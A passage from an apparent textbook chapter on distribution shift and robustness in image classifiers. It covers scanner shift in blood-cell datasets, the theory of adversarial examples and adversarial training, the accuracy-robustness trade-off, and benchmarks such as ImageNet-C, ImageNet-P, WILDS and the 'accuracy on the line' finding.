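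Sharma and Tapadiva also tested how well a linear classifier could identify an image's source dataset from its features. With equal numbers of each cell type from every dataset, the classifier averaged 99.7% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. It was almost as accurate within a single cell type, so differences in the mix of cells cannot explain the result. Images from different sources therefore barely overlap in feature space, and with so little overlap, importance weights become enormous or undefined.

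They then also changed the mix of cells by resampling each of the three target datasets to six mixes, from equal shares to 80% neutrophils, which gave 18 combinations of new source and new mix. They compared methods that use only unlabelled target images.

One method assumes that the scanner has shifted and rescaled the features, and reverses this by standardizing each feature's mean and spread across the new batch. This helped when the batch had equal shares of each cell type. It lowered macro-F1 by 0.07 to 0.08 when the mix was typical of adult blood or heavy in neutrophils, because the batch mean then mostly reflects neutrophils, and subtracting it removes part of what separates them from other cells. Another method estimates the new class frequencies and adjusts the predictions to match, as one would under pure label shift. It lowered macro-F1 in all 18 combinations, by 0.035 on average.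 Each correction assumes that only one thing changed, as in the smudge example, but here both the scanner and the mix of cell types had changed.

Sharma and Tapadiva's method uses the old classifier to predict each cell's type, then averages the features within each predicted type. It centres the data on the unweighted average of those five averages, so a large number of neutrophils no longer shifts the centre towards them. Averaged over the encoders, macro-F1 rose in all 18 combinations, by 0.059 overall, which recovers only a small part of the loss. Of the 270 individual encoder results, 29 got worse.

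The four datasets differ in laboratory, staining and preparation as well as scanner, so the study doesn't show how much of the drop the scanner caused. The split between training and test images in Acevedo ignored patient identity, which may have inflated the in-domain scores. DinoBloom's pretraining had already included all three target datasets, so none of them was entirely new to that family of models, though its performance still dropped.

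Sharma and Tapadiva also retrained a small DINOv2 encoder on labelled cells from Matek before fitting the classifier on Acevedo as usual. Macro-F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.78 on Matek, and from 0.61 to 0.76 on MLL23, which was not used in the retraining. Part of this gain probably comes from training a general-purpose encoder on blood cells from any source. Even so, retraining on labelled images from one additional source improved performance on a third source more than any of the label-free corrections did on average.

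## Sensitivity to small perturbations of the input

A blood-cell classifier used only in the laboratory where it was developed avoids distribution shift, but it can still misclassify a familiar image after a slight change. The size of the change needed to cause an error depends on how the change is chosen.

| Perturbation | What chooses it | Depends on the image | Depends on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
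| Random noise | Chance | Usually not | No |
| Natural corruption | Weather, a camera or a file format | Often | No |
| Adversarial perturbation | A search for errors | Yes | Yes |

Noise is one type of corruption, but it has its own row because its mathematics is simple. Other corruptions, such as fog, blur and compression, change neighbouring pixels together and are usually large enough for a person to see. If every image in use is foggy, the fog is also a distribution shift. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that nothing in the theory of adversarial perturbations requires intent, although the word "adversarial" suggests an attacker. They treat an adversarial perturbation as the worst case of ordinary noise, which takes little computation to find but rarely occurs by chance.

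Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for such perturbations in deep image classifiers. Given an image $x$ and a wrong class $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces the wrong answer while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \;\; x + r \in [0,1]^d$$

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it. The search was only approximate, but it found a barely visible perturbation for every image and every network tested. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square) reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still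 51%.

The perturbations also transferred between networks. Szegedy and colleagues took perturbations of average size 0.1, built against a linear classifier, and applied them to the inputs of a network with two hidden layers, which then misclassified 35.9% of the digits. Gaussian noise of the same size caused no errors. Many perturbations even caused errors in networks trained on entirely different images, so a good explanation has to explain why the perturbations transfer, as well as why such small ones cause errors.

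### Many small changes that add up

The linear case already shows most of the difference between random and adversarial changes. Suppose a classifier's cat score minus its dog score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in an image, and every weight is either $+a$ or $-a$. Now change every number by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. All the effects add up, and the score moves by

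$$0.01 \times a \times 150{,}528 \approx 1{,}505a$$

If chance decides each sign instead, most of the effects cancel. The total has an average of zero and a standard deviation of

$$0.01 \times a \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 3.9a$$

Both changes have an L-infinity norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of 3.9, but their effects differ by a factor of $\sqrt{d} \approx 388$, where $d$ is the number of values in the image.

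Suppose the margin is 20a. Random signs would flip the answer only with a deviation of more than five standard deviations, which happens about once in eight million tries. A change aligned with the weights needs only 0.00013 per value, about a thirtieth of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. Equal weights favour the attacker most under an L-infinity limit, but under an L2 limit the worst direction has $\sqrt{d}$ times the effect of a typical random one, whatever the weights are.

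### From flat boundaries to curved ones

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this result to nonlinear classifiers. Their argument concerns the decision boundary, the set of images on which two classes have equal scores. Let $r^*$ be the smallest L2 change that takes an image across the boundary. Then draw $m$ random patterns, allow only combinations of those patterns, and let $r_S$ be the smallest allowed change that flips the answer. If the boundary is flat enough, then with high probability and up to constants,

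$$\|r_S\|_2 \approx \sqrt{d/m}\;\|r^*\|_2$$

The factor is $\sqrt{d}$ when $m = 1$, where the change is pure random noise, and 1 when $m = d$, where the attacker can use any change. The values in between are perhaps more worrying. If $m$ is 1% of $d$, the change only has to be ten times larger than when $m = d$, which may still be hard to see. Fawzi and colleagues also changed a network's answer with an invisible pattern made of copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016".

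The theorem has two conditions. The boundary between each pair of classes must be smooth, and it must curve very little compared with its distance from the image. Fawzi and colleagues define curvature $\kappa$ by fitting the largest possible ball against the boundary at its most sharply bent point and taking one over the ball's radius. For every class $k$ whose boundary is close enough to matter, at distance $\|r^k\|_2$, the requirement is

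$$\kappa\,\|r^k\|_2 \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{d}$$

where $\zeta$ is at least 1 and depends on $m$ and on the permitted chance of failure. The corners where three classes meet do not count. For $m = d/100$, the ball's radius must be at least 500 times the distance to the boundary. For a single random direction in a 224 × 224 image, it must be at least 750,000 times that distance.

In experiments on four networks, with 1,000 images each and $m$ as low as $d/100$, the average ratio of $r_S$ to $r^*$ was within 10% of the $\sqrt{d/m}$ given by the formula. Fawzi and colleagues also plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries. The slices were flat enough to satisfy the condition with $m$ around $d/1000$, although a slice may miss the most curved part of a boundary. These results are good evidence that the formula holds for partly random noise. For one random direction, the condition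 is far stricter than anything they checked, so $\sqrt{d}$ is better treated as an approximation for real networks than as a theorem about them. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives the same scaling for linear classifiers with random weights, and reports that the bounds also accurately predicted the robustness of deep image classifiers.

### Layer gains and local linearity

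The square-root-of-d argument compares random changes with adversarial ones, but it does not explain why the nearest error is so close to the image. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

Szegedy and colleagues calculated limits on how much each layer can magnify a change in its input. Multiplying these limits gives an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. For example, eight layers that each magnify a change up to fivefold could together magnify it up to 390,625 times. The bounds were large in the networks they examined, but they cautioned that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist. The direction that one layer magnifies most may be one that the next layer shrinks, making the network's true magnification much smaller than the bound.

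Some of the gain is real, however. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports an experiment in which the largest gain, reached by tiny changes in the right direction near individual samples, was about a thousand times the network's empirically computed Lipschitz constant. The gain was large only close to each sample. A bigger problem for this explanation is that gain means little without the margin, because rescaling the scores changes both by the same factor without moving any decision boundary.

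Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the linear classifier above. ReLU layers are linear over large regions, and developers favour such layers because they are easy to train. If the network is nearly linear around an image, one calculation of the gradient should be enough to find a damaging change:

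$$\delta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$, it made a maxout network (a type built from piecewise linear units) misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The same attack raised the error of a purely linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, so adversarial examples do not require depth or strong nonlinearity. If they arise because networks behave almost linearly, that would also explain why the same example can fool different networks, since networks that learn similar weights for the same task would be vulnerable to the same perturbations.

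The most direct objection to the linear explanation comes from *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), which computed where ReLU networks switch from one linear piece to another. Images and their fast-gradient versions lay on different pieces, and the network switched pieces more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. That conclusion seems too strong, because a path can cross many pieces whose slopes barely differ, and the boundaries that Fawzi and colleagues plotted were nearly flat. The result does rule out the literal claim that one linear formula covers both the image and its altered copy.

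The linear argument also assumes that the margin is smaller than 1,505a, since otherwise the shift would not flip the answer. But if two classes differ slightly in every pixel, the margin also grows with the number of pixels. High dimension alone therefore does not make a classifier fragile. Training must also produce weights that respond to many faint patterns, and the linear argument does not explain why it would.

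### Predictive features that break easily

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that faint patterns in images do predict the label. On this view, a dataset contains both robust features, such as the shape of an ear, and non-robust features, whose correlation with the label is just as real but can be reversed by a tiny change to the image. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the network learns to use both. This account resembles the one for shortcuts, except that a non-robust feature can keep predicting the label on every new image from the same source.

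The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) used CIFAR-10 training images. For each image, the researchers picked a random target class, added a small perturbation that made an existing network predict that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like ordinary photographs with random labels. A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, against 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, the target was always the next class in the list, so anything the new network learned from the visible object would point to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained information about the target class that also applies to real photographs. This explains why adversarial examples made for one network often fool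 another, since different networks trained on similar data would find the same fragile patterns.

In a published reply, Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and a new network learned almost nothing useful about real images from them. Some adversarial examples are apparently just flaws of a particular network. Work cited in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) also shows that adversarial examples exist in networks with random weights, which have not learned any features from data. The experiment of Ilyas and colleagues shows that networks use fragile predictive features, but such features cannot be the only source of fragility.

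Some of these features may be textures. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested 118 vision models and compared their accuracy under attack with their scores on 106 benchmarks of similarity to biological vision. Scores on tests of whether a model classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict had some of the strongest positive correlations with accuracy under attack. The models differ in many other ways, though, so the correlation does not show that relying on shape made any of them robust.

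### Ordinary errors in noise

Ford and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples need no special explanation once a network makes some mistakes in random noise. Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ makes a network err on a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image. If the boundary is flat, its distance from the image is

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error of 1%, the distance is 0.23. The noise itself has a typical length of 0.1 × 388 ≈ 39 in a 224 × 224 image, so the nearest error is about 170 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the errors that attacks found on real image classifiers and got roughly matching distances.

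Part of the argument does not require a flat boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if 1% of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the shape of the set of errors. The theorem applies only to the noisy copies, so the conclusion about the clean image still depends on the boundary being flat.

The formula also shows why training on random noise gives little protection. To move the nearest error out to a distance of 0.5 at the same noise level, the error rate in noise would have to fall below 3 in 10 million, which is too low for a normal test set to measure. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried training on two kinds of random noise as a control. The resulting networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the fast-gradient examples, about the same as the 89.4% for the network trained without noise.

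This account explains errors under attack by errors on noisy inputs, but it does not explain why a network errs on 1% of noisy copies. The linear and feature-based explanations may still account for those errors. The account implies that robustness to noise and robustness to attack should improve together, as long as the boundary stays roughly flat.

### Features that share dimensions

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store what they have learned. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. In 100 dimensions, at most 100 directions can be at right angles to one another, so a layer with 500 features has to let some directions overlap. Reading the value of feature $j$ from its direction $v_j$ then gives

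$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,\big(v_j^\top v_i\big)$$

where $h$ is the layer's output, $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and each direction has length one. The sum is interference from the other features. On ordinary inputs most features are absent and the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many of them slightly, with signs chosen so that the interference accumulates. This is the aligned change of the linear case again, with features in place of pixels.

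*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested whether overlaps between feature directions make networks vulnerable to attack, using small networks that had to represent evidence for $k$ classes in $m$ dimensions. Attacks found by gradient search closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When $m$ equalled $k$, the feature directions became orthogonal and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Between separately trained networks, 98% of attacks transferred when correlations in the data forced the networks into the same arrangement of features, compared with 5% when the arrangement was free to vary.

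These results are clear-cut partly because the task is simple. The label is the class with the most total evidence, and an attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the true label. With orthogonal features, the network can compute the label correctly, which leaves nothing for an attacker to exploit. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the formula for the best attack holds for any linear classifier, so it does not by itself establish superposition as the cause.

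Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and inserted a narrow layer before the class scores. They measured how well the overlap between class directions predicted the effect of an attack on the other classes' scores. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, and 0.16 when it had ten. According to Shi and colleagues, adversarial robustness in these networks stayed low and roughly constant across widths, while robustness to corruption followed clean accuracy. So attacks kept working through some other mechanism as the overlap mattered less. This experiment supports Stevinson and colleagues' decision to claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability.

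Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, they found that increasing superposition made the networks more vulnerable to attack, and that training the networks against attacks reduced superposition. The features of a real network are not known in advance, so for ResNet-18 they used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that reconstructs a layer's activity from a few learned features at a time. It reconstructed the activity of attack-resistant networks more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition.

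Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) also used sparse autoencoders in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, but to count how many features a network effectively uses. If superposition causes the weakness, training against attacks should always lower this count. The count fell by up to 60% on some ten-class tasks but doubled on some two-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks become robust by adding features if they have spare capacity and by dropping some if they don't. Both studies depend on how well the autoencoder recovers the true features, which nobody can check directly, so neither settles how much superposition contributes to the weakness in a full-sized network.

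Several of these explanations can be true at once. Near-linearity makes the search easy, fragile features and interference could each explain why a nearby error exists, and the noise argument connects that error to a more familiar kind of error. None of them gives a method for removing the weakness from a trained network. The main practical method is to search for bad perturbations as part of training.

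### Training on the worst perturbation found

Adversarial training replaces each training image with the most damaging nearby version that a search can find. It changes empirical risk minimisation by adding a maximum inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Adversarial training alternates between an inner maximization and an outer minimization. The inner step searches for the change to the input, of size at most $\epsilon$, that raises the loss most. The outer step adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed input. Group DRO has a similar form, with groups of images in place of perturbations.

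For a linear two-class model under an L-infinity limit, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst change lowers the margin of the correct class by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1,505a in the earlier example. Deep networks have no such formula, so Goodfellow and colleagues approximated the maximum with one fast-gradient step and trained on an equal mixture of the ordinary and adversarial losses. This training reduced a maxout network's error on fast-gradient examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%.

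In 2017 Madry and colleagues popularised the min-max formulation and used a stronger search, projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes many small steps and returns to the permitted region after each one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves the image to the nearest point within $\epsilon$ of the original. When the loss is curved, several small steps can follow it more accurately than one large step. The additional gradient calculations make training considerably slower.

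However well adversarial training works, it guarantees nothing about the finished network. The loss has many local peaks as a function of $\delta$, and gradient steps may stop at a low one. Suppose the search finds a perturbation with a loss of 0.3 when another within the same limit has a loss of 6. Training then uses only the loss of 0.3. As Brau and colleagues put it, the procedure minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and reducing that bound does not limit the worst-case loss itself.

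Training can make a network's errors harder to find by following the gradient. A network might lower its training loss by becoming flat or jagged right around the training images, so that the gradient no longer points towards the errors that remain nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking. Hoak and colleagues excluded seven models from their comparison because a standard set of attacks could not run on them, which they attributed to altered or masked gradients. They suggest that earlier reports had overestimated the robustness of these models, whose first layers imitate the visual cortex.

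The protection is also specific to the norm and size of the perturbations used in training. Because it applies to the training images, its effect on new images has to be tested. A proof of robustness would need an upper limit on how much a perturbation can change the scores, which a known Lipschitz constant can provide.

### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Madry and colleagues reported 95.2% for a normally trained wide network on CIFAR-10 and 87.3% for the same architecture after adversarial training. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues argued that such a loss cannot always be avoided and gave a simple data distribution where it is unavoidable.

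Each example in their distribution has a label of $+1$ or $-1$, one strong cue and many weak cues. The strong cue is also $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label, say, 95% of the time. Suppose there are 10,000 weak cues, each drawn from a Gaussian with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. One weak cue is nearly useless, but the average of all of them has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may change every number by up to 0.06 cannot flip the strong cue, but can move the mean of each weak cue from 0.03 to −0.03 times the label. A classifier that relies on the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time.

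A classifier can therefore use the strong cue and score 95% with or without the attack, or use the weak cues and score nearly 100% without it and nearly 0% with it. Tsipras and colleagues proved that mixing the two does not avoid the problem. If the strong cue matches the label with probability $p$ and the clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

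For $p = 0.95$ and a clean accuracy of 99%, the limit is 19%. Unlimited training data would not raise this limit, because it follows from the distribution.

The proof depends on the two classes overlapping after the attacker perturbs the images. In 2020 Yang and colleagues tested whether real image classes overlap in this way. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels were 0.21 apart in L-infinity norm, and the closest test and training images with different labels were 0.22 apart. The usual attack limit, $\epsilon$, is 0.031. If images of different classes are always more than $2\epsilon$ apart, no perturbed image can lie within $\epsilon$ of both classes, and a rule that gives each point the class of the nearest possible image would be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust up to $\epsilon$. By this measure, CIFAR-10 does not force a trade-off between accuracy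 and robustness at 0.031. Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to current training methods, which in their experiments either failed to make networks smooth enough around the data or made them generalise worse.

This reply shows that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone could learn it. The rule requires finding the nearest of all possible images, but a developer has only 50,000 training images. Nearest-neighbour classification on raw pixels, using only those images, gets fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 test images right. A finite sample can also miss rare images that lie close to another class.

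Goodfellow and colleagues reported an early case with no trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. On MNIST, adversarial training lowered the clean error of their original network from 0.94% to 0.84%, and that of a larger one from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. MNIST is easy, and its classes are much further apart than those of CIFAR-10. At the usual attack sizes, the evidence is consistent with a trade-off that comes mostly from limited data and imperfect training. In CIFAR-10, the argument from class separation applies only to changes of up to about 0.1 per pixel value, which is half the smallest gap between classes.

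## How robustness is measured

Testing a network against attacks takes a new search for each image and network. Corruptions are easier to test because a researcher can alter a set of images once and use it to test every network. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) did this with the ImageNet validation images in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their test, ImageNet-C, is the most common one for corruptions.

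### ImageNet-C and its error scores

ImageNet-C has 15 main corruptions in four groups.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

A program applies each corruption at five severities, which gives 75 altered versions of each image and 3.75 million images in total. Many corruptions are partly random, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions and supply four others for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). Earlier studies had found that training a network on one kind of blur did not prepare it for other kinds, so a network trained on the test corruptions could score well and still fail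 on new ones.

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog often hides the object, while extra brightness rarely does. To compensate, the corruption error divides a model's errors by those of a reference model, AlexNet, a convolutional classifier from 2012. If $E_{s,c}^f$ is the error of model $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, then

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{ref}}}$$

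Suppose a model's error rates in fog, from the mildest severity to the strongest, are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%, and the reference model's are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95%. The sums are 250 and 395, so the corruption error is 250/395, or 63.3%. The model therefore makes about 63% as many errors as the reference, while its average error rate on foggy images is 50%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the corruption errors over the 15 corruptions.

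A model can lower its mCE merely by becoming more accurate on clean images. Suppose the reference has a clean error of 40%, and a new model has a clean error of 20% and errors of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 75% in fog. The new model is 20 points better at every severity, and its corruption error is 295/395 = 74.7%. But fog costs it exactly as many points as it costs the reference. The relative corruption error subtracts the clean error first:

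$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^{\text{ref}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{ref}}\big)}$$

For the new model this is (295 − 100)/(395 − 200) = 100%, so it is no more robust than the reference by this measure. If the model with a corruption error of 63.3% also has a clean error of 20%, its relative corruption error is 150/195 = 76.9%, which means fog increases its error less than it increases the reference's.

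Hendrycks and Dietterich's results for real networks show how much the choice of score matters.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |

ResNet-50 has a much lower mCE than AlexNet but a slightly higher relative mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness itself barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet-50. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but has a lower mCE, so clean accuracy does not explain every difference in mCE.

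Relative mCE can also mislead. A network that guesses at random among the thousand classes has an error of 99.9% on both clean and corrupted images, so its relative mCE is zero. It makes sense to report mCE and relative mCE alongside the clean error.

Any average also depends on which corruptions it includes. Seven of the 15 are noise or blur, so these two groups make up almost half of the weight in the mCE. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has no occlusions, translations or rotations.

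### Answers that flicker

Hendrycks and Dietterich's second test, ImageNet-P, includes translations and rotations, and it measures whether a network's answer stays the same through a series of small changes. Each sequence has more than 30 frames. In a translation sequence, for instance, the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the answer changes. If it changes $c_i$ times in sequence $i$, then for $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each,

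$$\text{flip probability} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_m}{m\,(n-1)}$$

Frames in a noise sequence do not build on one another, so the prediction for each one is compared with the prediction for the clean first frame. A network's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's. If a network's prediction changes at 3 of 30 steps and AlexNet's changes at 6, the network's flip rate is 50%. The mean flip rate is the average over ten kinds of perturbation.

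When an image gradually changed size, a ResNet-18 changed its answer at 15.6% of the steps, or between four and five times in 30. The size changes were not chosen to fool it. This flip rate ignores the correct label, so a network that labels every image "dog" gets a perfect score of zero. It can also rank networks differently from mCE. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using batch averages, made VGG-19 more robust to corruptions but less stable on these gradually changing sequences.

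### Photographs from new sources

The images in these tests are altered copies of ImageNet photographs. Natural-shift tests use different photographs, so they can include changes that nobody knows how to program.

| Test | Contents | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs gathered by repeating ImageNet's procedure | Small details of selection and labelling |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes | Style and medium |
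| ImageNet-A | Photographs from 200 classes that a ResNet-50 misclassified | Difficulty for that network, with no single visual cause |
| ObjectNet | Household objects that people photographed at home, following instructions | Background, rotation and viewpoint |
| FMoW-WILDS | Satellite images | Year and region |
| iWildCam-WILDS | Wildlife photographs from automatic cameras | Camera location, with its angle, lighting and background |
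| Camelyon17-WILDS | Tissue samples that may contain tumours | Hospital, with its staining and imaging methods |

The last three belong to WILDS, a collection of datasets with distribution shifts that arise in real applications. FMoW-WILDS, for example, has training images from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 to 2018. A model's score is its accuracy in the region where it performs worst.

The tests differ in how well they isolate the cause of a drop in accuracy. ObjectNet controls for background, rotation and viewpoint, but only 113 of its 313 classes are also in ImageNet. ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so a ResNet-50 scores close to zero on it by construction. Comparing ResNet-50 with a different network on this test is therefore unfair to ResNet-50.

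Researchers measure more than accuracy on these images. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) compared which connections inside a network respond strongly to each class. In InceptionV3, a trained image classifier, their measure of the average difference between classes fell from 0.365 on ImageNet to 0.064 on ImageNet-R. They offer the measure as a diagnostic of the network's internal structure, and it does not replace counting errors.

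### The accuracy line

A drop in accuracy from one test set to another is hard to interpret alone, since some of it may be normal for any network with that clean accuracy. To find out what is normal, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on the original distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one. They transformed both accuracies with $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For many pairs of datasets, the points then fell close to a straight line.

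$R^2$, the share of the variation that a line explains, was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, another reproduction of that dataset. It was 0.996 from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, 0.990 for fog on CIFAR-10, and 0.984 for the satellite images. Nearest-neighbour classifiers fell on the same CIFAR-10 line as deep networks, as did half-trained networks and networks trained on as little as 1% of the data. One accuracy almost determines the other here, whereas bounds like that of Ben-David and colleagues limit only how far apart the two accuracies can be.

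Miller and colleagues explain how such a line can arise with a simple model. Two classes are Gaussian clouds with means $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The shift changes the mean $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length one, and the standard deviation to $\gamma\sigma$. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$,

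$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The first term on the right is a line through the origin that every classifier shares. The second term differs between classifiers, but a random direction in high dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so this term is typically small, of size $1/\sqrt{d}$. With $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$, a classifier that is 95% accurate on the old distribution is 87.5% accurate on the new one, and one that is 99% accurate drops to 94.8%.

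Effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues proposed in 2020, is the vertical distance from this line:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{ood}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{id}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta(\cdot)$ is the out-of-distribution accuracy that the line predicts from in-distribution accuracy, rather than a constant. The line is fitted to the accuracies of models trained only on the original distribution. In the example, a model that scores 95% on the old distribution and 90% on the new one has an effective robustness of +2.5 points. A model that scores 99% and 93% has −1.8 points, although it is more accurate on both distributions. Effective robustness is therefore useful for judging whether a method raises out-of-distribution accuracy beyond what in-distribution accuracy predicts, but not for choosing a model to deploy.

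*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses a similar correction for language models. It compares scores on pairs of out-of-domain tests at several points during fine-tuning, after removing the part of each score that in-domain performance predicts. Without this step, two tests could appear related only because a better model tends to do better on both.

### When the line breaks down

The linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy fails badly on Camelyon17. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue from the training hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on tissue from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Strong data augmentation reduced it, and Miller and colleagues suspect that similarity between images from the same slide or hospital contributes to it.

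Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 also gave a poor fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. The noise has equal strength in every direction, whereas natural images vary much more in some directions than in others. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the images within a class, the score of a linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}$ without noise and $\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta + s^2\|\theta\|^2}$ with noise of standard deviation $s$. The increase depends on $\theta$, so two classifiers with the same clean accuracy can lose different amounts of accuracy under noise. Miller and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the noise the same covariance as CIFAR-10 images, and $R^2$ rose to 0.93. These results are a good reason not to treat noise as representative of other shifts.

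Training on other data can also move a model off the line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line when fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images, but followed a different line when fine-tuned on the wildlife photographs. The meaning of "in-distribution" is also less clear for such models, since the term covers only the task data, not the pretraining data.

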